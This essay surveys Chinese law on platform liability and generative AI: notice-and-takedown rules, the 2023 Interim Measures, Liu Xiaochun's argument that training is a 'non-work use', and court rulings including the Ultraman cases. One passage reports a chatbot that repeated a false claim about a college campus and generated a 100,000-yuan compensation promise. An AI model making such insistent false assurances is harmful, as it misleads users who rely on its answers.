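# Liu Xiaochun on Platform Liability and the Responsibilities of Generative AI Providers

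## Liu Xiaochun and the Chinese rules on platforms and generative AI

Liu Xiaochun (刘晓春) is a legal scholar at the law school of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing who writes on internet platforms and intellectual property. In March 2019 she published an article on platform liability under China's E-Commerce Law, which had come into force that January. The article dealt with notice-and-takedown, which requires a platform to remove or block infringing content after a rights holder gives proper notice. In a 2024 article on generative AI, *生成式人工智能数据训练中的"非作品性使用"及其合法性证成*, published in *Legal Forum* (法学论坛), she argued that training a model on copyrighted works is a "non-work use", meaning one that copyright does not cover.

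Both articles bear on the wider question of how far China's rules for internet platforms should apply to generative AI service providers, which are companies that offer the public text, images, audio or video from an AI model, whether or not they built the model. A platform is mostly liable for reacting too slowly to what its users do, while a publisher is liable for what it publishes. A company whose model generates a picture on request partly resembles both, and Chinese law gives it duties of both kinds.

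### How a platform becomes liable

The core rules for platforms are articles 1194 to 1197 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021. Suppose an illustrator finds that a user of a picture-sharing site has posted one of her drawings without permission.

Article 1194 sets out the general principle that a user or a company running a service is liable if they infringe another person's rights through a network. Here the user is the infringer, and the site only stores the file.

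Under article 1195, the illustrator can send the site a notice that includes her real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. The site must promptly forward the notice to the user and take "necessary measures", such as deleting the picture, blocking it or disconnecting the link. If the site delays, it becomes jointly liable with the user, but only for the additional harm caused by the delay. For example, if she sends the notice on June 1 and the picture stays up until July 1, the site shares liability for the harm in June but not in the months before.

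The user can object under article 1196 by sending the site a declaration of non-infringement with evidence, such as a license. The site passes the declaration to the illustrator and tells her that she can complain to the authorities or sue. If the site receives no notice of a complaint or lawsuit within a reasonable time, it must lift the measures and put the fox back up. For intellectual property disputes on online marketplaces, the E-Commerce Law sets this period at fifteen days.

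Under Article 1197, a site that knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user, even if it received no notice. This is a form of contributory infringement, or liability for helping another person infringe. Most disputes are over whether the site "should have known". For example, the streaming company iQIYI sued ByteDance, whose Toutiao app had recommended users' clips of the television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace* while the show was still on air. According to a commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the clips drew a very large number of views, and iQIYI argued that ByteDance knew or should have known that they infringed.

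Wang Ying's (2025) commentary on article 1195, *《民法典》第1195条(“通知—删除”规则)评注*, treats the notice rule as a special case of article 1197. That makes sense if a notice is one way for a platform to learn of an infringement. Wang also reads "necessary measures" as covering more than the three examples in article 1195. In Wang's view, how fast a platform must act depends on the type of service, the accuracy of the notice, the certainty of the infringement and the kind of right at stake.

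Scholars disagree about liability for mistaken notices. Cheng Xiao (2020), in *论我国《民法典》网络侵权责任中的通知规则*, holds that a rights holder must pay for loss caused by a wrong notice even without fault, whereas Wang would require intent or negligence. If the illustrator misidentified the fox in good faith and despite taking care, she would have to pay only under Cheng's reading.

Lawyers often call this arrangement a safe harbor, a rule that spares an online intermediary from damages for users' infringements if it meets set conditions. The term fits American law better than the Civil Code because, as Xu Wei points out in *網路侵權中通知移除制度的檢視與完善*, the American notice rule is an exemption from liability, while the Chinese rule is a ground for it. An American platform that ignores a notice loses the exemption, but the rights holder must still prove that the platform is liable. Under article 1195, failing to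 act on a valid notice creates the liability. The Chinese rule covers personal rights such as reputation as well as copyright.

China does have something closer to the American model in a 2006 State Council regulation on copyright online. A site that stores users' files owes no damages if it meets these conditions:

- it identifies the service as storage for users and publishes its own name and contact details;
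- it has not altered the users' works;
- it neither knew nor had reason to know of the infringement;
- it earned nothing directly from the work;
- it removes the work on notice.

Xu is skeptical about how well the system works. In theory, it gives platforms an incentive to remove too much. In practice, Xu finds, courts award so little in damages that platforms often prefer to break the rule and pay.

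### When a model draws the picture

Now suppose nobody posts the drawing. Someone asks an image generator for a fox in a red coat, and it returns a picture very close to the illustrator's.

The Civil Code procedure covers a rights holder, a platform and a user who put something online, but this user only typed a prompt. They may never have seen the original and may never show the result to anyone. If they have not infringed, the provider cannot be jointly liable with them. Forwarding the notice to them doesn't help much either. Someone who uploads a file can usually explain where it came from and perhaps produce a license, but someone who typed eight words doesn't know whether the fox is a copy. The question is then, once again, whether the provider itself infringed under article 1194.

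There is also very little to delete. The output sits in one user's chat history, and removing it from there doesn't change the model. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contain no separate file of the fox that an engineer could find and delete. The illustrator has no web address to put in her notice and can at best supply the prompt.

The model may also generate the same fox for another user from a different prompt. On a storage site, a second upload is a new act by a user, but here the provider's own system repeats its earlier act. This also complicates compensation. Xu Wei (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that compensation for possible future copies should depend on how likely the model is to produce them. Xu would keep awards low, partly because one person's exchange with a machine usually reaches few people, and would not make the provider compensate for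 harm that arises downstream from the infringing output.

Scholars disagree about how much of the old procedure survives this. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, an article on the tort liability of AI providers, describes a systemic failure of notice-and-takedown. It proposes a new category of network service provider, liable only for fault but with a duty to prevent infringement as well as respond to it. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, wants less change. Xiong accepts that AI platforms differ from storage and search services in where the content comes from and how it is produced. But Chinese courts have long extended the storage rules by analogy to new kinds of service, and Xiong would have them do so again. Xiong would adapt the remedy, so that "necessary measures" can include changing the model's parameters where a particular prompt reliably reproduces the infringing content.

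Wang's open-ended reading of "necessary measures" leaves room for this, though it was not written with AI in mind. Xiong's test seems workable if the same prompt returns the same fox every time, but it is much less useful if the copy appears once in five hundred attempts, or under prompts the illustrator never thought to try. The analogy also fits poorly with the 2006 condition that a storage site leave its users' works unaltered, since here no user supplied a work. Courts have faced the problem since at least February 2024, when the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against an AI platform that generated images of Ultraman (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026).

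### What the Interim Measures require

By then, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies had issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which were released on July 13, 2023 and took effect on August 15. These are administrative rules, so a provider that breaks them answers to the authorities. The illustrator's claim still rests on the Civil Code and copyright law, though a judge may consider the Interim Measures when deciding how much care the provider owed her.

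Article 22 defines a provider as any organization or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (an API, which lets other companies' software call the model). A company can therefore be a provider without having trained a model. Article 2 limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China and excludes organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. In *平衡与发展*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) expected this limit to lighten the burden on model development considerably and to reassure companies that use AI only internally.

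Under article 9, a provider bears the responsibility of a "producer of online information content". The term comes from CAC rules of 2019, which distinguish those who create, copy or publish content from the platforms that spread it and the people who use those platforms. Read literally, article 9 treats the image generator's provider like the person who posted the fox rather than the site that stored it.

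Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think the fit is poor because users, not providers, prompt the content. They add that to work out the extent of the duty, one has to read article 9 together with the Cybersecurity Law, the 2019 rules and the agreement that each provider must now sign with its registered users. That agreement can divide rights and duties but, in their reading, cannot shift all responsibility onto the user.

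Xiong attributes much of the trouble in copyright cases to the regulators' texts, which do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service. Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, treats the provider as both content producer and platform manager, with a duty to review content. A provider that fails in that duty would in principle bear only supplementary liability, with a right to recover what it paid. One that knew or should have known would be jointly liable and might even owe punitive damages. Yang's result is close to article 1197, which suggests that calling the provider a "producer" affects its liability less than it appears to. A duty to the regulator over illegal content does not by itself make the provider a direct infringer of copyright.

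Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them or restrict, suspend or end their service.

This differs from the Civil Code procedure in ways that suit the fox example fairly well. The duty starts whenever the provider discovers the content, possibly through a complaint from the illustrator, since article 15 requires a complaints channel. The provider has no uploader to notify and no objection to wait for, and the remedy extends to the model itself. But the text alone leaves open whether a copied drawing counts as "illegal content", which article 14 does not define. Sun and Zeng think the phrase probably refers to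 the content prohibited under article 4(1), a list that runs from subversion and terrorism to pornography and false information. Respect for intellectual property appears in a separate item of article 4.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC had published a first draft on its own on April 11, 2023, and it was a good deal harsher. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from control toward innovation in the three months between the two. These are the main changes to the provider's burden:

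| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Filter it and prevent its return within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All providers, before launch | Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilize society |
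| Users' real names | Provider must demand them | No such clause |
| Penalties set by the measures themselves | Up to termination of service, with fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of service |

Sun and Zeng describe the general shift as one from duties of result to duties of conduct. Under the draft, a provider would have broken the rule if its training data contained one false statement, whereas the final text requires it to show that it tried to comply. This brings the Interim Measures closer to the Civil Code's treatment of platforms, where liability depends on fault, which means breaching a duty of care by failing to take reasonable precautions.

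They attribute much of the change to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The timing also fits a broader shift in mood. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, note that Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies and encouraged them the day before the release.

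Some requirements became stricter in the final text. It has a longer list of forbidden grounds of discrimination, as Jia and Wang observe, and it adds a duty to sign service agreements. On Sun and Zeng's reading, a provider may have to hand over the training data and algorithms themselves in an inspection, whereas the draft required only descriptions. Providers can also still be fined, because article 21 first refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes, which carry their own fines.

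The draft already made the provider responsible as producer of the generated content and covered access through an API, as Sun and Zeng explain in their earlier analysis, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Neither point changed much in July. The three-month rule did change, though probably by less than Sun and Zeng suggest when they write that providers no longer have to prevent illegal content from coming back. The July version dropped the deadline, but article 14 still includes further training as a means of correction. If the fox counts as illegal content and the provider knows its model keeps drawing it, deleting one picture is hardly enough.

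A smaller edit, in article 7, matters more for Liu's work. The draft required that training data contain no content that infringes intellectual property, so a pirated drawing in the dataset would have been a violation in itself. The final text requires that providers not infringe others' lawfully held intellectual property rights when they train a model. Whether they violate this rule by training on someone's drawing depends first on whether such training infringes copyright, and Liu argues in the 2024 article that it does not.

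## Liu's argument that AI training falls outside copyright

Training a model involves copyright because it starts with copying. A developer collects works into a dataset, then adjusts the model's parameters until they reflect patterns in the dataset. If the illustrator has put her fox on the open web, a complete copy may well be stored on the developer's servers. Copyright includes the reproduction right, which gives her control over copies of her work. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) of Han Kun warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that courts may well find that loading and storing works for training infringes this right.

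If AI training falls outside copyright, as Liu argues, developers would not need to license works or rely on fair use, the exceptions that allow some uses without permission or payment. Getting a license from every rights holder is hardly practical for millions of works.

### Why Liu calls training a "non-work use"

Liu gives three reasons. First, training is "non-specific", meaning that it isn't directed at any particular work. A developer with ten million drawings has no interest in this one drawing of a fox. Second, training is an intermediate step in production, so the copy is an input that nobody needs to look at. Third, training improves generative AI as a basic tool, which people then use for many purposes unrelated to the drawing. Liu concludes that the developer isn't using the drawing as a work and therefore needs no permission and owes no fee.

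Li An used the same Chinese term for this idea before Liu did, in *机器学习的版权规则* (2023), and took it from the copyright scholars Alain Strowel and Abraham Drassinower. Li compares it with trademark law, which covers the use of a sign to show where goods come from. A grocer who writes "apple" on a box of apples isn't using anyone's trademark, and so doesn't need a legal excuse.

Li also finds a loose precedent in the 1996 conference that produced the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Negotiators had to decide how to treat the temporary copies that a computer makes when someone views a web page. The draft treaty counted these copies as reproduction but allowed an exception. Denmark objected that they weren't reproduction, Norway wanted the treaty to exclude them explicitly from the reproduction right, and the conference dropped the article. This supports Liu's general approach but does little to support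 her argument about datasets because, as Li points out, developers mostly keep training copies for a long time, and the final treaty treats storing a protected work in digital form as reproduction.

The benefit to a general tool is a different kind of reason from the other two. It may be a good reason to permit training, but it doesn't show that the developer made no use of the work. Software is a difficult example for this argument because, as Li notes, copying a program to run it still infringes, even though the person copying it wants only its function.

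### A general model and an add-on model

The scope of Liu's argument depends mainly on the claim that training is not directed at any particular work. Two illustrative cases, which do not come from her abstract, help to test this claim.

Liu's claim fits fairly well for a general language model trained on millions of books, because leaving out one novel would change very little. Even early models used many books. Li reports that authors suing OpenAI put the number at 7,000 for GPT-1 and estimated more than 350,000 for GPT-3. But if the same text appears many times in the dataset, the model may memorize it and reproduce it later. The training has then singled out that text, even if nobody intended it. Developers also care whether their data includes books. *從技術本位到利益平衡*, by Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), cites the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, which says that AI companies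 choose published books precisely because they are rich in expression.

An add-on model is a small extra component that steers a general image model toward one subject. In a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court, a user had made one from a few pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. This training targets one character, and without those pictures the add-on would not exist. Liu's other reasons don't help much, because although the copying is still an intermediate step, it leads to more pictures of Ultraman, and the result is hardly a general tool. Her reasons therefore give little ground for excluding this kind of training from copyright, although her conclusion is about generative AI training in general.

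Some cases in between are harder. Suppose a company trains an add-on on all four hundred of the illustrator's drawings so that users can order new pictures in her style. The training targets her rather than any single work, so the add-on might pass Liu's test if the test is only about individual works. That seems wrong if the test is meant to separate learning in general from taking something from a particular person.

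Zhang and Wang describe the problem as a matter of degree. If every item in the training set were the same work, the parameters would amount to a digital representation of that work. If the items had nothing in common, it would be hard to match the parameters to any of them. Somewhere between these extremes, training passes from taking protected expression to learning ideas and styles, which copyright doesn't protect. Zhang and Wang think neither engineers nor lawyers can measure where this happens. They are confident, though, that training a general model differs from fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a narrower set of material.

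### Intermediate steps and general tools

Li An accepts that non-work use exists but would apply it far more narrowly than Liu would. Li reserves it for "non-expressive" learning, where the system produces no creative content. One developer, for example, took about 500,000 photographs from news reports and extracted 44,773 faces to train a face recognition system. The developer wanted facts about faces, and nobody would use the system as a substitute for the photographs. A model that writes or draws is "expressive", and Li would apply copyright to its training.

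This challenges the claim that training is merely an intermediate step, and Li supports the challenge with the history of the player piano, which reads its music from holes in a paper roll. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of the sheet music, because no one could read it and it worked as part of a machine. Congress reversed the result the next year. People had come to accept that the piano still played the tune for listeners, even if nobody could read the roll. A training copy is rather like the roll, in that a machine reads it but people read or look at the eventual output. The comparison is imperfect because a roll plays one particular tune, while a general model usually produces something new.

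Li allows for that difference by dividing expressive learning in two. If a developer trains on many authors' works to learn common ways of writing or drawing, Li would treat the training as fair use but let authors opt out. Li's example is Microsoft's Xiaoice, whose developers used the paintings of 236 well-known artists. If the developer aims to imitate one author, Li would require a license. This deals with the illustrator's four hundred drawings better than Liu's test does, because Li considers the author as well as the individual work. Wang Jing (2024), in *类型化视角下人工智能数据训练著作权规则研究*, would similarly treat generative training as fair use with an opt-out, because it draws on the expressive value of works.

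Zhang and Wang question both the claim about intermediate steps and the claim about general tools, though they do not name Liu. They agree that copyright does not restrict reading, whether by a person or a machine, but argue that it can restrict making a copy in order to read it. They note that an American court refused to excuse company scientists who photocopied journal articles for their files, although the scientists probably wanted only the facts. In their view, the immediate purpose of finding patterns is not enough to justify the copy, and courts should also consider what the developer or deployer ultimately uses the model for.

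The same general model might help a doctor with a diagnosis or write novels for sale, and only the novels compete with the books in the dataset. Zhang and Wang would therefore weigh the model's use, the harm to the market for the original works, and any measures to prevent copied output. Medical use would probably be fair. Fine-tuning on one type of work to produce art for people to enjoy would probably infringe. A general model could also qualify as fair use if its developer took effective steps against memorization.

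Under their approach, the legality of the copying could depend on events years later, because a developer often trains a general model before it knows what customers will do with it. Liu's rule avoids this practical difficulty, but only because it doesn't account for differences that matter a good deal to the people whose work is in the dataset.

### Whether authors lose out

Liu argues that generative AI has changed the structure of creative incentives without weakening them overall, and that copyright need not be extended to training as compensation. The argument addresses a concern that follows from copyright's purpose. Copyright exists partly to make creative work pay, so free training might leave authors with less reason to create. The change in incentives could mean that money and opportunity move from some kinds of creative work to others. For example, an illustrator may lose small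 commissions while someone else makes an animated film that used to need a studio.

Copyright has never protected authors from competition as such, which counts in Liu's favor. Even Li An accepts that a new work may take some of an older work's market without causing unreasonable harm under copyright law, as long as the two aren't substantially similar.

But Li also thinks that broad training could replace authors as a group even when it replaces no individual work, and regards that as the greater loss. *大模型数据训练的后端补偿机制*, a 2026 article on compensation, likewise finds that AI displaces creators' labor and argues that rights holders should not bear the cost of a public benefit alone. Both concerns are compatible with Liu's claim about overall incentives. If the film-maker gains more than the illustrator loses, overall incentives are no weaker, but the illustrator has still lost her income,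 and her drawings may have contributed to that loss. Whether overall incentives have held up is an empirical question, and the answer could change as models improve.

### Exclusion or fair use

Liu considers "direct exclusion" from copyright generally better than fair use, which she calls "first in, then out" (先进后出) because the law first brings training within the author's rights and then excuses it. A successful defendant pays nothing under either approach, but the choice between them matters if the illustrator sues.

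Chinese courts usually decide first whether copyright covers the defendant's act, and only then whether an exception applies. Under Liu's rule, a claim about training fails at the first step, so the court does not consider the effect on the illustrator's market. Under fair use, by contrast, the provider has to justify copying that would otherwise infringe. Liu's rule would also settle the copyright question under article 7 of the Interim Measures.

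That is difficult in China at present. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve permitted uses, plus others that a law or administrative regulation provides for. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that training is riskier because the law has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则*, Wu Handong (2024) concludes that the law cannot yet exempt training and proposes a new category of fair use. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究*, would add one through the law's implementing regulations. Yi Jiming (2024), however, thinks fair use is feasible under the current framework in *大模型语料训练合理使用问题研究*. Zhang and Wang point to some support for this in 2011 guidance from the Supreme People's Court, which lets judges consider the American fair use factors, including market harm, where innovation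 really requires it.

Placing AI training outside copyright would avoid the problem with Article 24, because a court could read the reproduction right more narrowly. But the text of the law gives little support for that reading. Li concedes that no provision expressly limits infringement to using a work as a work, and Zhang and Wang object that Chinese copyright law has no concept of non-expressive use.

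Li had already given three reasons for preferring exclusion to fair use, although only for non-expressive learning. Exclusion makes the result easier to predict, which matters most to small companies that can't afford a long lawsuit. It also treats the developer as having done nothing wrong, rather than something excusable. And courts don't have to stretch fair use to cover every new technology.

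The main argument for treating training as fair use instead is flexibility. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成*, a 2025 defense of fair use, criticizes non-expressive use as all or nothing and prefers a rule that can balance innovation against authors' interests as the technology changes. Fair use would let a court excuse the general model but not the Ultraman add-on. It could also come with conditions, such as an opt-out. However, its results are uncertain, and the article itself calls for legislation or a judicial interpretation to make them more predictable.

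Limiting Liu's rule to broad training of general models would answer much of this objection. It would also make the rule somewhat less predictable, because courts would have to decide which training counts as broad. Even under her full rule, providers would still face other legal problems. Ye, Zhao and Lu warn that large-scale scraping can be unfair competition, for example if the resulting service substitutes for the site the data came from.

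### Paying without asking permission

Under a statutory license, a compromise between free use and individual permission, a developer may use works without asking but must pay a fee set by law. *生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可*, a 2025 article proposing such a license, argues that relying on fair use alone would sacrifice authors' interests. It also argues that a company controlling the rights to enough works could shut rivals out of AI development. A similar problem arose with player pianos. According to Li, large manufacturers had signed exclusive deals with music publishers, so lawmakers let any manufacturer record a song for a fee once its author had licensed it to one.

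Paying for a song on a roll is much simpler than paying for one drawing among ten million. Cao and Fan reject the statutory license because of its transaction and management costs. The 2026 article on compensation adds that the money would be hard to distribute and often wouldn't reach the creators whom AI has hurt. It proposes collecting money at a later stage, first through profit-sharing agreements between AI providers and the organizations that manage authors' rights, and eventually through a special tax. The money could fund creative projects and retraining.

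A tax of this kind would not require training to infringe copyright, so a government could accept Liu's view and still tax AI services to support illustrators. Her view that incentives are intact overall counts against compensating authors through copyright, but it doesn't rule out helping them in other ways.

Liu does not seem to have published a reply to these critics, and the dispute remains open. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the law professor Hu Kaizhong argued that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use, a defense that developers there increasingly rely on. A provider sued today would take a considerable risk by relying only on the argument that training falls outside copyright.

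Another proposal, made in *AIGC大模型数据训练版权规制的终端转向*, is to regulate the model's output instead. It would make a provider liable when a user infringes copyright with its model, unless the provider can prove that it took care during training to prevent copied output and repeat infringements. The illustrator could then do nothing about the copy of her fox in the dataset, but if a user infringed with a copy of the fox, the provider's liability would depend on how it had trained the model.

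## Court rulings on infringing and false AI output

If training falls outside copyright, as Liu argues, the illustrator has no copyright claim over the copy of her fox in the dataset, but she can still sue if the model produces a copy. Liu's reasons for calling training a non-work use hardly apply to that output, because it reproduces a particular drawing and is made for people to look at. This is an inference from Liu's view, as she has no known comments on liability for output or the court rulings about it.

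### Ultraman from another company's model

The Guangzhou Internet Court issued the first Chinese ruling on a copy of this kind. In late December 2023, SCLA, a Shanghai licensing company with exclusive rights to Ultraman in China, found that users could generate images of the character on a website. SCLA sued, and the court ruled on February 8, 2024, about a month after the filing.

The operator of the website, which the judgment calls Tab, had connected it to another company's image model through an API, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024). King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the prompt "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to one of the protected images, and that asking for long hair produced the same character with long hair.

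The court held the operator liable for infringing SCLA's copyright itself, not for helping a user infringe it. SCLA's own prompts had produced the pictures. According to a catalogue note to the English translation of the Guangzhou Internet Court's judgment (2024), this may be the first case anywhere in which a court held the operator of a generative AI service directly liable.

To find copying, the court looked for access to the earlier work and substantial similarity. It presumed access because Ultraman is famous and streams on major Chinese platforms. That is slightly odd because the company had not trained the model, so what matters is whether the developer's dataset contained Ultraman. It very likely did, given how closely the output resembled the character.

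The court found that pictures that kept part of the original design and added new features infringed the adaptation right. Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, object that the court should first have decided whether copyright can protect the generated content. The objection has some merit for adaptation, which in Chinese law means making a new original work from an existing one, but it matters less for the plain copies.

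The operator argued that the Interim Measures did not apply to it because it had only connected to someone else's system. The court rejected this under article 22, which covers services offered through an API. The operator does not appear to have invoked the safe harbor, which would have been a poor fit because no user had uploaded an Ultraman picture to Tab.

SCLA asked for 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded it 10,000, including its costs. The court also ordered the operator to stop the site from producing pictures substantially similar to Ultraman in response to related prompts. The operator had already blocked some keywords, but others still produced such pictures during the trial. SCLA also asked the court to make the operator delete Ultraman from the training data, but the court refused because the operator had not trained the model.

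The court considered Tab's fault when deciding damages. It found that Tab had fallen short of the Interim Measures in three ways: it had no complaint channel, did not warn users against infringing, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

Some of these lapses have little to do with the harm. A complaint channel would have let SCLA report the problem without suing. But a labeled picture is still a copy, and a warning to users does little to stop a model from drawing Ultraman whenever someone types his name. The court reasoned that users may not understand the risk of infringement, and that labels protect rights holders as well as the public. It also cautioned against overburdening providers, and it considered the pictures' limited reach and the operator's partial efforts when setting the award.

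### A platform for building Ultraman models

SCLA (Shanghai Xinchuanghua in Chinese) filed a second suit twelve days after it won the first. The law firm CMS summarizes the case as *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co*. The defendant ran the platform where users had trained and published Ultraman add-ons, which other users could apply to generate a recognizable Ultraman from their own prompts. The platform displayed such pictures and add-ons on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

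In this case the operator did invoke the safe harbor. It argued that it merely integrated open-source models, supplied no training data and left the uploading to users. On September 25, 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court partly agreed. It found no direct infringement, because there was no evidence that the platform had joined with its users to supply the infringing works. It also held that the platform did not necessarily have to screen training images or output in advance. But it rejected the safe harbor defense and found contributory infringement, because the platform should have known what its users were doing and had not taken reasonable care.

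According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the court reasoned that the platform earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. It also reasoned that anyone browsing the homepage could see the infringement, because Ultraman is well known and the add-ons' cover pictures showed him plainly. An ordinary storage site might lose its protection for much the same reasons.

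Predictability was the factor specific to AI. The output of a general model is random enough that its operator can hardly foresee a particular copy. An add-on trained on Ultraman reliably draws Ultraman, which made the copies easier for the platform to foresee and prevent. By the same reasoning, the illustrator would have a stronger case against a provider if someone had built an add-on from her drawings than if a general model produced her fox once by chance. Her drawings are presumably less famous than Ultraman, though, so she would find it harder to show that the platform should have recognized them.

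The court also considered the platform's precautions. The user agreement said the platform would not review uploads, and the platform blocked the content and started checking for intellectual property problems only after SCLA sued. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. That inference seems fair for a homepage full of Ultraman content, but it could be harsh in other cases, because a platform that fixes a problem after a complaint supplies evidence against itself.

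The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering them and prevent further infringement. It awarded 30,000 yuan of the 300,000 SCLA had claimed. It refused to order the platform to delete everything users had uploaded.

SCLA appealed, arguing that the platform had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the first ruling on December 30, 2024. Hogan Lovells explains that the appeal court saw no reason to apply unfair competition law to conduct that copyright law already covered. The court also viewed the late cleanup more favorably, as a sign that the platform's business model did not aim at an unfair advantage.

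Both rulings bear on Liu's argument about training. Ma and colleagues read the first as recognizing data input and training as fair use, and therefore refusing to order the deletion of training data. Hogan Lovells describes a more tentative remark that fair use could in theory cover images made with AI if there is no evidence of unreasonable harm to the copyright owner. On either reading, the court treated the question as one of fair use, whereas Liu would place the copying outside copyright altogether.

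On appeal, SCLA also described the service as training targeted at Ultraman. The appeal court disagreed, because the platform produced Ultraman models only when particular users supplied Ultraman material. This complicates Liu's claim that training is "non-specific", because the user who built the add-on targeted one character even though the company that provided the tools targeted none. The result may therefore depend on whose conduct a court examines.

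On November 3, 2025, the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai cleared a platform with a similar feature but held a user directly liable for training and publishing an add-on of Medusa, a character in an animated series. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) attributes the platform's success to its complaint mechanism, the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement and the lack of evidence of fault. The judgment was not yet public at that point, so it is hard to know whether the platform had promoted the add-on or how obvious the copying was. If a complaint form and a contract clause were enough on their own, platforms could avoid liability with very little effort.

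Ma and colleagues see a consensus in the three copyright cases that a platform does not infringe directly when users supply both the training pictures and the prompts. This describes the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases well. But in the Guangzhou case, Tab's users supplied only the prompts, and the court held its operator directly liable.

### A wrong answer and a promise to pay

False output raises a different problem, because the person complaining is usually the user. On June 29, 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a college and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After Liang gave it the admissions information from the college's own website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet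 Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

The court first found that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it cannot make a binding declaration or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to convey its own offer, and nothing else it did suggested that it wished to be bound by the chatbot's statements. The court also thought that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. A company that programs a chatbot to announce its actual refund policy would presumably be in a weaker position, because it would be using the system to state its own intentions.

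Liang also claimed in tort. The court applied the Civil Code's general fault rule, article 1165, instead of product liability, under which a producer can be liable without fault. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report four reasons beyond the fact that the Interim Measures speak of a "service":

- a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality test;
- its answers are not normally highly dangerous;
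- the provider cannot foresee or control them well enough;
- liability without fault could hold back the industry.

The word "service" is weak support by itself, because the regulators who chose it were not deciding who should pay for harm. The argument about control is stronger, though it will weaken if providers get better at preventing errors. The argument about danger depends on what people ask the AI.

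Liang said that he had missed his chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the facts. The court classed this as purely economic loss, and causing such loss is wrongful only if the provider breached a duty of care. Copyright is an exclusive right, so unauthorized copying can be wrongful in itself, but nobody has an exclusive right to correct information about a college. This difference helps to explain why fault decided Liang's whole claim, while in the Guangzhou case it affected only the damages.

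The court described three duties of care. A provider must strictly check for toxic, harmful and illegal content. It must tell users clearly that answers may be wrong, with prompt warnings where important interests are at stake. It must also use industry-standard technical measures to make answers more reliable. The court thus required reasonable effort toward accuracy but did not require every answer to be correct. It added that services in fields such as healthcare, counseling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements.

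This provider had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The court found no fault and no proof of loss, and concluded that the wrong answer had not materially influenced Liang's decision about applying. The safe harbor did not apply because no third party had posted anything.

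Cheng Xiao, commenting on the case alongside Song and Wu's report, calls the duty concerning prohibited content an obligation of result, meaning that the provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. This could matter a good deal to the illustrator, because if a copied fox counted as prohibited content, the provider would be at fault however careful it had been. The court did not need to decide whether infringing copies count. In both Ultraman cases the judges examined the providers' precautions in detail, which would have been largely pointless if the copy alone proved fault.

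Liang proved no loss, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a false answer had seriously hurt someone. CTILS raises the possibility of mental harm or death, especially among minors and other vulnerable users, and leaves open what precautions are necessary.

### Notice-and-takedown on the Guangzhou facts

The lawyer Ivy Liang, of Gowling WLG, concludes from these rulings that a provider's duty rises with its control and commercial benefit. This fits the Hangzhou platform, which profited from add-ons it could easily have removed, but it fits Tab less well, since Tab's operator had little control over the model and was still directly liable. Several scholars would have handled such a case through notice-and-takedown. To compare their proposals, suppose that SCLA had first sent Tab's operator a screenshot of the prompt and the picture.

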